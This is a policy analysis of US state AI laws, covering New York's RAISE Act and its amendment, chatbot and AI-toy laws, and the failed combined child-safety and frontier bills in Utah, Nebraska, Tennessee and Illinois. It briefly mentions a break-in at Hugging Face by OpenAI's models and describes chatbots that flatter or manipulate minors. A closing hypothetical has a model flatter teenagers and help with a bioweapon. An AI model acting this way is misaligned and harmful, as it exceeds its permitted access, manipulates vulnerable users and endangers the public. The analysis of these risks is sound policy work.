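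Developers also had to write a safety protocol, publish it with redactions, and let the attorney general see a much fuller copy on request. They had to keep records of their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The attorney general could seek a court order and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 had set its penalties as percentages, which would have come to about the same amounts for the cheapest model it covered. But the RAISE Act was milder than SB 1047 because it imposed no duties before training and did not require a shutdown mechanism.

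In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, a statement on the New York State Senate website, Gounardes (2025) asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car "with no seatbelt or airbags". The bill contained nothing about children, and the rest of his statement was about scams, cybercrime and OpenAI's warning that its latest model was close to helping novices reproduce a known biological threat.

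### The deal with the governor

New York's governor can kill a bill by not acting on it, a move called a pocket veto. Hochul used nearly all the time she had, and the RAISE Act would have lapsed at the end of 2025 without her signature, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

The deadline gave Hochul leverage to ask for a "chapter amendment". Under this custom, the governor signs a bill as passed and legislators promise to change it in the next session. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) explains that no rule obliges them to keep the promise, though no legislature has yet broken one. Hochul had used the method on about one bill in seven, more than any governor before her.

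The technology industry spent millions of dollars lobbying against the bill, according to its sponsors in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Ha (2025) reported in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after this lobbying. Companies make most such requests in private, so her changes are easier to document than each company's requests.

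Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025. In her approval memorandum, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection was fair for the safety protocol, which the bill described as "reasonable protections and procedures" that would "appropriately reduce" the risk. The final law instead lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover. But her objection doesn't explain why the final law lowered the fines or dropped the ban on unsafe release, which legislators could have kept while adding the list.

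Two events that autumn made California's law an attractive model. Newsom signed SB 53 in September, giving Hochul a text that another large state had already adopted. Then, on 11 December, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws. Matching California would make it harder for opponents to argue that companies faced conflicting rules in every state. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that Hochul made her signature conditional on the changes.

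In December 2025, legislators agreed to a revenue-based threshold, lower penalties and a new state office, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The Senate passed the promised amendment 58 to 1 on 28 January 2026, and the Assembly passed it on 11 March, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. Hochul signed it on 27 March.

She signed eight days after the original act was due to take effect, on 19 March according to the law firm Alston & Bird. On paper, New York therefore had a ban on unsafe release and $30 million penalties during those eight days, though nobody appears to have tried to enforce them.

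### What was lost and what was gained

The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the entire original act and replaced it with new text.

| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as the amended RAISE Act |
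| Safety framework | Published with redactions; fuller copy for the state on request | Published with redactions, plus a report on each new model | Published, plus a report on each new model |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
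| Ban on unsafe release | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| New state office | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by developers | None; the existing Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
| Start | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |

The act's greatest loss was its ban on releasing unsafe models. The original version also required safeguards against unreasonable risk, regardless of what a developer had committed to in its own protocol. The final version requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but the developer writes that framework itself. The attorney general can still sue a developer for violating its framework, but she can't use the act to challenge weak commitments if the framework covers the required subjects.

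The maximum fines fell by 90 per cent. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. The final text also no longer mentions court orders to stop a violation.

The change in threshold matters most for well-funded companies with little revenue. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion from investors, spends $400 million training a model and has not yet sold anything. The June text would have applied to it in full. Under the final act, it must publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The act's fines for failing to publish or report apply only to large developers, so these duties have little force for the start-up.

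Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline but greatly reduced what companies must report. The June text required companies to report unrequested autonomous behaviour by a model, the escape of its weights or a critical failure of controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The final text uses a definition nearly identical to California's, under which they must report stolen weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is hurt.

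California concluded that its definition of a reportable incident did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. New York's final act probably would not have covered it either, though the June version probably would have required a report. New York companies may therefore almost never have to report an incident, but when they do, they will have to report it five times faster than California companies.

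The rewrite also widened the act in some respects. The number of deaths or serious injuries that makes a risk catastrophic fell from 100 to just over 50, and the definition now includes cyberattacks and models that evade human control. Unlike the June text, the act also requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

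The new office is the most important gain, and it goes beyond California's law. Large developers cannot operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that names their main owners, and they must share the office's costs. The office can make rules to implement the act and may consider requiring more reports or publications. It could use that power to close some gaps in incident reporting, but the power would be a weak basis for restoring the ban on unsafe release. Hochul said in September 2026 that the state could look into an AI "kill switch", which would probably need a new law too.

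The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so it lacks a useful protection in California's SB 53, which lets employees of frontier developers sue over retaliation. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has tried to fill part of the gap by publicising a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

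The office, called DIGIT, hired its first full-time official in September 2026, a lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. It opened registration in November, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register by 1 January. A week later, James announced a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Nobody has yet had to comply with the final act, so it is too early to know whether a specialised office will make up for lower fines.

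### New York's chatbot laws

New York adopted rules on companion chatbots a month before the legislature passed the RAISE Act. The rules came from two bills that Senator Kristen Gonzalez, a Democrat, first introduced in 2024. Legislators put provisions from both bills into the state budget, according to *Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (Gonzalez, 2025). The chatbot rules therefore did not need a separate vote at the end of the session, when the RAISE Act needed one.

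The companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, direct the user to crisis services and regularly remind users that they are talking to an AI, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. These duties apply to users of any age, although Hochul defended the law largely by pointing to lonely young people, WSHU (2025) reported.

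In June 2026 legislators passed a much stricter bill for minors. Gonzalez sponsored it in the Senate and Bores in the Assembly. According to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, both chambers approved it unanimously and James's office helped develop it. Bores was then running for Congress, and a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections, was campaigning against him. Hochul signed the bill on 28 October.

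The law bans companion chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe" features with users under 18. For example, a chatbot may not suggest that it has emotions, flatter the child or encourage secrecy. Providers must offer several methods of age assurance, including at least one that does not require a government document, and delete the data afterwards, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). A court could also order a company to shut down the chatbot and destroy data, Levy reported.

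On 24 November Hochul signed a five-year ban on making, distributing or selling toys with built-in AI chatbots. The ban takes effect after 90 days, too late for Christmas, and carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026). In the meantime, a task force will study how such toys affect children's development, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. Gounardes sponsored the ban in the Senate, and Rebecca Kassay sponsored it in the Assembly.

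The same legislators pushed both kinds of law. Each of the RAISE Act's two sponsors led a bill on children and chatbots the following year, and BillTrack50 lists Gonzalez among the RAISE Act's co-sponsors. Gounardes and Bores also got a bill through both chambers that would make developers disclose their training data, according to City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026). They were evidently still trying to regulate developers when they took up child safety.

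The overlap among outside groups is less clear. Common Sense Media (2026) had worked for more than a year on the bill for minors, and its founder publicly urged Hochul to sign it. The RAISE Act doesn't seem to have depended on that campaign.

New York offers some of the best support for the persistence reading, at least for Bores and Gounardes. But Gonzalez filed her companion chatbot bills before the RAISE Act existed, so her work on chatbots did not grow out of work on frontier models. And the laws on minors and toys mainly ban features and products, instead of relying on published frameworks and incident reports as the RAISE Act does.

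### What the survival proves

Supporters of frontier rules can point out that the RAISE Act, whose text covers only catastrophic risk, became law while chatbots filled the headlines. This counts against a strong version of the claim that child safety displaced catastrophic risk in AI policy. Hochul signed the act after the Raine lawsuit, the disclosure of Meta's rules and the Senate hearing with parents, and nothing suggests that she demanded a child safety clause in return.

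The timing makes this a weaker test than it looks, though. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, before the lawsuit and the Meta disclosure in August. The session's main chatbot measure was already in the budget, so legislators did not have to choose between a frontier bill and a popular children's bill in the last days.

The rival explanation, that the act survived because legislators rewrote it to match California's, explains the governor's signature but not the legislature's vote in June. The amended act lists wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI, a more obvious priority for California than for New York. But in June, California's SB 53 still dealt only with whistleblowers and public computing, so New York's legislators had no Californian law to copy when they voted almost unanimously to ban the release of unsafe models.

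The two explanations therefore apply to different stages. The legislature was willing to pass strict frontier rules, but the governor accepted only mild ones, much as Newsom had in California. The successes in California and New York were also not independent. If Newsom had vetoed SB 53, Hochul would have had no agreed text to fall back on, and she might have let the RAISE Act lapse.

Child safety was not clearly the reason the RAISE Act was weakened. Hochul's stated objection was about specificity, and the changes she obtained follow California's law rather than any chatbot bill. A hidden trade is possible, but there is no sign of one in the public record.

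Hochul's later decisions show how differently she treated the two subjects. She had criticized the RAISE Act as not specific enough, yet she signed a chatbot law with several categories that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum called broadly worded or undefined, according to Levy. Hochul was also running for re-election, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) described reining in big technology companies as a key part of her campaign. A ban on manipulative chatbots for children fitted that campaign and had passed without an opposing vote.

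The toy ban is an even clearer contrast, because it stops sales for five years while experts study the danger. From 2027, a company that sells a banned toy in New York could face a penalty of $15,000 a day, while a frontier developer that fails to register could face one of $1,000. The comparison is a little unfair, since failing to register is only a paperwork breach. But the RAISE Act no longer penalises releasing a dangerous model unless the release breaks the developer's own framework.

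## Can one bill cover both child safety and catastrophic risk?

Bores and Gounardes kept New York's frontier bill separate from their bills on chatbots and toys, but legislators elsewhere put both subjects in one bill. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* found combined bills in at least four states in 2026: Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. None became law. Holding political support together was harder than drafting the bills, since published plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection suit either risk. Illinois was the only one of the four to enact a frontier safety law, and it did so after the Senate sponsor gave up the part about children.

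### The common design

The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026), which Senators Storer and Bosn introduced on 15 January, would have required two kinds of companies to write, publish and follow a "public safety and child protection plan". The first was large frontier developers, defined much as in California's SB 53, with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The second was large chatbot providers, with at least $25 million in revenue and a chatbot that had a million or more monthly users and was likely to attract minors. OpenAI would have been both, while a company running a popular companion app on someone else's model would have been only a chatbot provider.

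The plan's contents depended on the type of company. A frontier developer had to explain how it decided whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it did about that risk, how it protected unreleased model weights from theft, and how it managed dangers from models it used internally. A chatbot provider had to explain how it assessed and reduced risks to minors and how it used outside evaluators. Both had to explain how they responded to incidents and when they would update their plans. A developer also had to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it released a new frontier model, and a provider had to do the same when it put a new model into its chatbot.

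The bill kept the usual definition of catastrophic risk. It defined a child safety risk as the risk that a chatbot would behave towards a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Self-harm by the child counted as an injury. Comparing the chatbot to a person let the drafters avoid a list of banned features, which can quickly go out of date. But recklessness usually means knowing about a danger and ignoring it, so a company would have had to imagine a person sending the chatbot's messages and then judge that person's state of mind.

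The comparison would have caused more trouble after a death. The bill gave a chatbot provider 15 days from discovering a child safety incident to report it to the attorney general. Filing the report would have come close to admitting that the chatbot had acted as a reckless person would, and a family's lawyers would have wanted that admission as evidence. The bill allowed the state to keep these reports from the public, but they might still have been used in a lawsuit.

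Frontier developers had the same reporting deadlines as in California but had to report more kinds of incidents. These included any theft or accidental release of a frontier model's weights, and a loss of control that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt. A developer would probably have had to report an event like the break-in at Hugging Face, which fell outside California's definition.

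Employees of either kind of company could report a danger to the public or to a minor, and sue if the company retaliated. The maximum penalty per violation was $1 million for a large frontier developer and $50,000 for a large chatbot provider, in each case 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for the duties. The bill did not make clear which maximum applied if a company in both categories broke a rule about children.

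The bill was mild compared with the strictest chatbot laws. It required no age checks, banned no features and gave families no right to sue. Its drafters applied SB 53's method to child safety, and the persistence reading predicts this kind of borrowing.

Other states varied the design. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) required two separate plans and placed duties about children only on large frontier developers, so those duties would not have covered companion apps from smaller companies, probably including Character.AI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* was the most ambitious version. It would have made frontier developers hire an outside auditor every year and banned them from using or deploying a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. It also shows how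 combining the two subjects can lead to drafting errors. The bill required every large chatbot provider to assess child safety risks but defined these as risks from a frontier developer's own chatbot. Read literally, this left a provider that had never trained a frontier model with nothing to assess.

### Utah

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, argued for HB 286 largely by citing the death of a teenager named Adam. The Standard-Examiner's *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans* reports that he told a committee the company behind the model Adam used had rushed it out to keep up with a competitor. Adam Raine's father had made a similar complaint about OpenAI to the US Senate. This complaint is probably the best argument for a combined bill, because hurried testing can miss both a chatbot's bad advice to a child and a model's ability to help with a weapon.

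The committee recommended the bill on 27 January by 8 votes to 0, with two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). Fiefia's announcement in Utah Policy, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, had put support among Utah voters at 90 per cent. That poll deserves some suspicion because it came from the bill's sponsor, but there was little sign of opposition in the legislature.

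In a one-sentence memo dated 12 February, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote that the White House was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, calling it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". According to Axios' *Scoop*, officials had spoken to Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks, urging him not to move the bill forward, and had suggested no changes that would make it acceptable.

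The House had already "circled" the bill, which means holding it without a vote, before the memo that people often blame for its failure. It did so at the request of its Republican majority leader, Casey Snider. Two bill trackers, PolicyRisk (2026) and FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), date the circling to 5 February, a week before the memo, but Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* places the memo a few days before the circling. White House pressure could still explain the delay, because the private conversations may have begun by then. The memo probably helped to keep the bill from coming back. The House returned the bill to the Rules Committee on 3 March and killed it three days later by striking its enacting clause.

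The memo gives no reasons, so it is unclear which half of the bill the White House disliked. The frontier half was more likely the target, because Trump's December order on state AI laws made an exception for child safety. If so, the child safety duties did not protect the rest of the bill. A bill on chatbots alone might not have passed either. HB 438, on companion chatbots, passed the House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

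### Nebraska

Nobody testified against Nebraska's LB 1083 at its hearing on 9 February. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026) lists supporters from both causes, including the attorney general's office, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Nebraska Catholic Conference and the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that promotes rules for frontier AI. Storer made the bill her priority for the session, which normally improves its chance of being debated.

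The committee then voted 7 to 0, with one member absent, to advance the bill with an amendment that replaced its entire text with that of Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 939* (2026), a chatbot bill by another senator, Dave Murman. Murman's bill would have required platforms with human-like chatbots to put users' interests before profit, barred minors from the human-like features, and let people sue. The unanimous vote is therefore not evidence that members supported combining the two subjects. The committee statement does not explain the change. Members may have rejected the frontier rules, or they may just have wanted to use Storer's priority designation for Murman's text.

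That text failed too. On 24 March, the day the committee filed its amendment, legislators attached a different chatbot proposal, from Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026), to LB 525, a farm data bill that the committee's chairman, Mike Jacobson, had introduced at the governor's request. LB 525 passed 49 to 0 on 10 April, according to LegiScan's *NE LB525* (2026), and the governor approved it four days later. The legislature postponed LB 1083 indefinitely on 17 April without a floor vote, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026).

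The chatbot rules in Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) apply from July 2027. Operators must tell minors that they are talking to AI and take reasonable measures against sexual content, simulated romance and simulated emotional dependence. They must also have a protocol for users of any age who mention suicide. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 in civil penalties from an operator. The law requires no published plan, risk assessment or incident report, and it has no section on whistleblowers or frontier models. LB 1083 would have applied methods from frontier law to child safety, but it did not pass, and LB 525 did not adopt those methods.

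Nebraska comes closest of the four states to a case of displacement, because a committee replaced a text covering both risks with one covering only chatbots. But this would count as displacement only if the frontier rules had otherwise had a good chance of passing, and there is no evidence that they did.

### Tennessee

Tennessee's HB 1898 got further than any other combined bill. Three House panels approved it in March without a dissenting vote, and the full House passed it 94 to 0 on 16 April, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). But the day before, the Senate had sent its own version, SB 2171, back to the Commerce and Labor Committee, where it stayed. House members could therefore support the bill with little expectation that it would become law, so the bill had less support than the vote suggests.

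Supporters of Tennessee's bill had tried to avoid Utah's problem. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project told a state advisory council that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the text now reflected its feedback, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026). He also argued that the bill fell within the administration's exceptions for child safety. StateScoop reported that amendments limited the bill to large companies, narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk, and required public summaries instead of fuller disclosure.

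StateScoop could not establish which changes the White House had requested, and some may have come from elsewhere. In January, Nebraska's bill already had the same thresholds of $500 million, $25 million and one million users, and a similar clause allowing the state to accept compliance with a federal reporting standard. Doris was also an advocate for the bill, so he had good reason to assure officials that the White House was satisfied. If his account is right, the administration was willing to negotiate over a bill much like the one it had called unfixable in Utah, but the concessions did not win over the Senate.

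Separate chatbot bills did only slightly better. Besides the two that legislators turned into studies, TACIR lists one that became law, a ban on chatbots presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals. TACIR's summary of HB 1898 describes it as another chatbot bill and does not mention catastrophic risk. At least some officials evidently knew the bill for its provisions on children.

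### Illinois

Two Democrats sponsored the combined bills in Illinois. Representative Daniel Didech filed HB 4705 on 29 January, and Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed SB 3261 five days later. Edly-Allen's bill went to a subcommittee on AI and social media and got no further, according to Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026). Didech's went back to the Rules Committee in March, but Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* (2026) shows ten more members signing on as co-sponsors on 8 May.

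On 13 May, Senate Democrats announced a package of eight bills that separated the subjects. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence* that Edly-Allen's SB 315 covered catastrophic risk and Senator Laura Ellman's SB 316 covered companion chatbots. SB 315 had the same title as Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), a bill on frontier models alone that had been before the Senate in the same session. Moore (2026) reported in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* that Edly-Allen said she switched bills because of "recommendations and red lines" that had emerged in negotiations. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in those talks.

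SB 315 then passed quickly, by 52 to 5 in the Senate and by 110 to 0 in the House on 27 May (Schweikert, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. By then Didech was its House sponsor, so both legislators who wrote the combined bills ended up supporting the narrower one.

Most of SB 315 follows the California and New York laws, and its reporting deadlines and maximum fines match New York's. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, the first such requirement in a state frontier AI law, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

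The audit survived the split of the combined bill, but the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk did not. In Dougherty (2026), *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, pointed out that as a result a company could follow its framework faithfully, pass its audit and still release something dangerous. TechNet, an industry group, worried instead that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Because auditors mainly compare a company's conduct with its own promises, they need less judgement than TechNet feared but provide less protection than Wisor wanted.

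Legislators added rules on who may carry out an audit after the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that his next-door neighbour would have qualified as an auditor. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that Anthropic, the Secure AI Project, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency contributed to the amendments.

The child safety half did worse as a separate bill. SB 316 passed its Senate committee without a dissenting vote but never became law. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of technology companies, objected to its broad definition of a companion and to its right for individuals to sue, which the combined bill had not included. Splitting the subjects had let legislators write stricter rules on chatbots, which gave the industry more to oppose. Child safety still had political appeal, and on 31 July Pritzker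 signed a law on how social media companies treat minors (Szalinski, 2026, *Pritzker signs law regulating how social media platforms interact with children*).

| State | Combined bill | Furthest point | How it ended | Separate bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | HB 286 | House committee, 8–0 | House struck the enacting clause, 6 March | Chatbot bill HB 438 failed in the Senate |
| Nebraska | LB 1083 | Committee, 7–0, but with all its text replaced | Legislature postponed it indefinitely, 17 April | Chatbot rules became law in LB 525 |
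| Tennessee | HB 1898 / SB 2171 | House, 94–0 | Senate sent its version back to committee, 15 April | Two chatbot bills became studies; a ban on chatbots posing as therapists became law |
| Illinois | HB 4705 / SB 3261 | Committee stage | Sponsors moved to SB 315 in May | Frontier bill SB 315 became law; chatbot bill SB 316 did not |

### Connecticut's omnibus law

Connecticut put companion chatbots and frontier models in one law, SB 5. The Senate passed it 32 to 4 on 21 April 2026 and the House 131 to 17 on 1 May, according to International Business Times UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026). Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026) gives 27 May as the date of enactment.

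Connecticut's rules on frontier models are narrow. Developers must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, investigate any report for catastrophic risk and act at once to remove any danger they find, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*. They must also keep the whistleblower informed and report to their directors every quarter. These duties go beyond a ban on retaliation, but the law does not require the published safety frameworks that are central to the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

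SB 5 also combines its subjects differently from the four failed bills. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) describes its 67 pages as a set of separate AI bills linked together. The chatbot rules and the frontier rules have no common plan, and the law also covers hiring software, synthetic media and layoff notices. Senator James Maroney and his colleagues had worked on AI legislation for years, despite the governor's threats to veto earlier versions. In such a long negotiation, a modest duty on a few large developers can pass as one item among dozens.

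The governor gave the frontier provision little emphasis. The Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026) puts children first in its title and mentions AI regulation second. This could mean that child safety helped the provision pass, which would be a benefit of combining the two, or equally that the provision was too small to need help. Nobody appears to have tried to pass it separately in Connecticut that year, so it is hard to know which is true.

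### Why the combined bills failed

The low passage rate for state bills could explain why all four failed. MultiState estimates that fewer than 15 per cent of state bills become law. If each combined bill had a 15 per cent chance and the outcomes were independent, all four would fail 52 per cent of the time (0.85⁴). The Utah and Tennessee bills probably had a better chance than that, because they had passed committees unanimously. The outcomes also weren't fully independent, because the four bills shared much of their wording and a flaw in the design could have hurt them all. Four related bills in one session can't establish that combining the subjects makes a law less likely.

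White House pressure is the best explanation for what happened in Utah, and it may have influenced Tennessee, but there is no public sign of it in Nebraska. Illinois senators said they would go ahead despite federal threats, and the state then kept its rules on frontier models and dropped those on children. Fear of Washington is a poor explanation for that choice, because Trump's order exempted child safety and a legislature trying to avoid a fight would have dropped the frontier-model rules instead.

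The results split along party lines. The combined bills died in three legislatures with Republican majorities (Nebraska's is officially nonpartisan), while Democratic Illinois and Connecticut each enacted some frontier AI rules. But these cases cannot separate the effect of party control from that of White House pressure, because a Republican president has the most influence over Republican legislators. Republicans were not opposed to the idea itself. They sponsored the bills in Utah and Tennessee, and every Tennessee Republican who voted on the House floor voted yes. The resistance seems to have come more from legislative leaders and Senate committees than from ordinary members.

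Complexity is a weaker explanation. Connecticut's law is far longer than any of the combined bills. Legislatures also often combine unrelated subjects, and Nebraska's passed chatbot rules together with farm data rules with no votes against. But a combined bill gives anyone who objects to one half a reason to oppose the whole, which matters more when the objector is a powerful company or the White House.

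Company support explains more in Illinois, where Anthropic backed both HB 4705 and SB 315. OpenAI publicly supported SB 315, which it said would help create a "de facto nationwide approach" together with the laws of California and New York. Neither the California law nor the New York law covers children, so a child protection plan would have made Illinois an exception. OpenAI supported Adam's Law in California that same year, so it did not oppose all rules on children. But a wish for uniform rules can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI accepted the yearly audit, which also set Illinois apart.

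Edly-Allen's remark about "red lines" is the clearest public evidence of bargaining in any of the four states, but Moore's account doesn't identify who set them. It could have been a company, Republicans whose votes she wanted, or colleagues who preferred to handle chatbots separately. The bargain doesn't fit the usual account, in which child safety displaces catastrophic risk. The sponsor gave up rules on children to get a frontier law, whereas Nebraska's legislators dropped the frontier rules and kept the chatbot rules.

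## Would child safety rules reduce catastrophic risk?

In a state with chatbot rules but no frontier safety law, the rules can reduce catastrophic risk only as a side effect, if they lead a company to find or fix a danger that legislators did not have in mind. Most of these rules are unlikely to do that. Telling a child that a chatbot is a machine, for example, does not reduce a model's ability to help build a weapon. Requiring tests before release could do more, but only if legislators define the danger broadly.

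### Duties inside the conversation

Almost every new state chatbot law requires operators to tell users that they are talking to AI, according to *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a survey by the law firm Orrick. Someone who wants help with a pathogen or a cyberattack already knows that, and the reminder does not change the chatbot's answer. Disclosure is faintly connected to loss of control, because a model that had escaped supervision might pose as a person to get someone to run a program or send money. But such a model would not be following its operator's disclosure rules.

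A crisis protocol needs software that detects during a conversation that a user may be suicidal. Orrick warns companies that this may require classifying users' intent in real time. A company could use much the same technique to detect someone planning an attack, though no chatbot law requires it to. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in Adam Raine's case, which suggests that detection achieves little without a good response. Software that monitors users' messages would also miss a danger that began with the model.

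Engineers enforce content limits by training a model to refuse requests and by filtering its output, and they use the same methods to block requests for help with weapons. But the child safety statutes address harms such as sexual content, simulated romance and encouragement of self-harm. A company can comply by restricting the version minors use and leaving the adult version unchanged, in which case an attacker using the adult version would face no new restrictions.

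Age assurance does the least to prevent a catastrophe, because an adult attacker passes the check and gets the full product. Age checks can even make it easier for a company to relax restrictions for adults. In *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on internet policy, notes that Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would relax most of ChatGPT's mental health restrictions and offer erotica to adults behind an age gate. Erotica has no bearing on weapons, but companies could use the same reasoning to relax other limits. Identity checks might in principle help police trace an attacker, but New York's law of October 2026 prevents this by requiring providers to delete the data, which is the right choice for privacy.

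### Duties inside the company

Testers can do much of the risk assessment that Adam's Law requires by posing as teenagers, as Common Sense Media's testers did. But testing whether a model gives a novice real help with a pathogen requires biologists who can tell a working method from a plausible but wrong one, and tests for cyberattacks and loss of control require other specialists. A model could behave perfectly with a tester posing as a 14-year-old and still give an attacker the help they need. The most likely benefit is extra time for these other tests if a company delays a release to finish its child safety tests.

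Auditors check what the law tells them to check, so an auditor examining a company's treatment of children would have no reason to review its weapons tests. Experience with one kind of audit could still help with the other, because both need people who can obtain and interpret an AI company's records. That experience may pass from frontier AI audits to child safety audits, the opposite of what supporters of child safety rules expect. Illinois's frontier audits begin in January 2028, a year before the deadline for California's first audits of children's chatbots.

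Child safety reporting rules can help reduce catastrophic risk only if they require descriptions of individual incidents, not just totals. SB 243's yearly counts of referrals to crisis services could reveal a growing problem with suicide, but not one with weapons. A report on a particular event is more useful because an investigator may discover a cause that nobody asked about, such as a safeguard that staff had switched off. Nebraska's LB 1083 would have required such reports on harm to children.

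Whistleblower protection is the easiest tool for child safety and catastrophic risk laws to share, since employees can report problems that no legislator foresaw. An engineer who sees managers cut testing short may not know whether the result will be a suicide or a cyberattack. But a law must cover that engineer, and Nebraska's chatbot law, unlike SB 53, does not protect whistleblowers.

Liability gives a company a reason to look for dangers that nobody has listed. A ruling that a chatbot is a product could help victims of an attack as well as bereaved parents, and plaintiffs are already suing over violence. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, cites a lawsuit that blames OpenAI for helping to plan a school shooting. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (2026), Calvert says Florida's suit against OpenAI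 will probably give other plaintiffs a model to follow, whether or not the state wins.

However, the incentive weakens as the harm grows. Public Knowledge put OpenAI's value at $500 billion and called the occasional wrongful death suit a "mere nuisance" to it. A pandemic could do many times more damage than any company could pay for. A company can't lose more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't make it as careful about such a risk as the public would want.

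### A model with both faults

Suppose that in 2028 a company with $2 billion in annual revenue releases a general assistant in California. The company used more than 10^26 operations to train the underlying model and rewarded it for replies that users rated highly, so it learned to please them. The model tells lonely 15-year-olds that nobody understands them as well as it does. It also complies with a stranger's request for help with a biological weapon, and provides substantial help.

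| Fact | Do California's chatbot laws bring it to light? | Does SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant flatters lonely teenagers | Probably, through the risk assessment before release and later the audit | No |
| How often it refers users to crisis services | Yes, through annual figures | No |
| The company's own tests found real help with weapons | No | Yes, through its assessment of catastrophic risk |
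| The company never ran a demanding weapons test | No | Only if its framework promised one |
| A stranger got the help, but no attack followed | No | No, because nobody was hurt |
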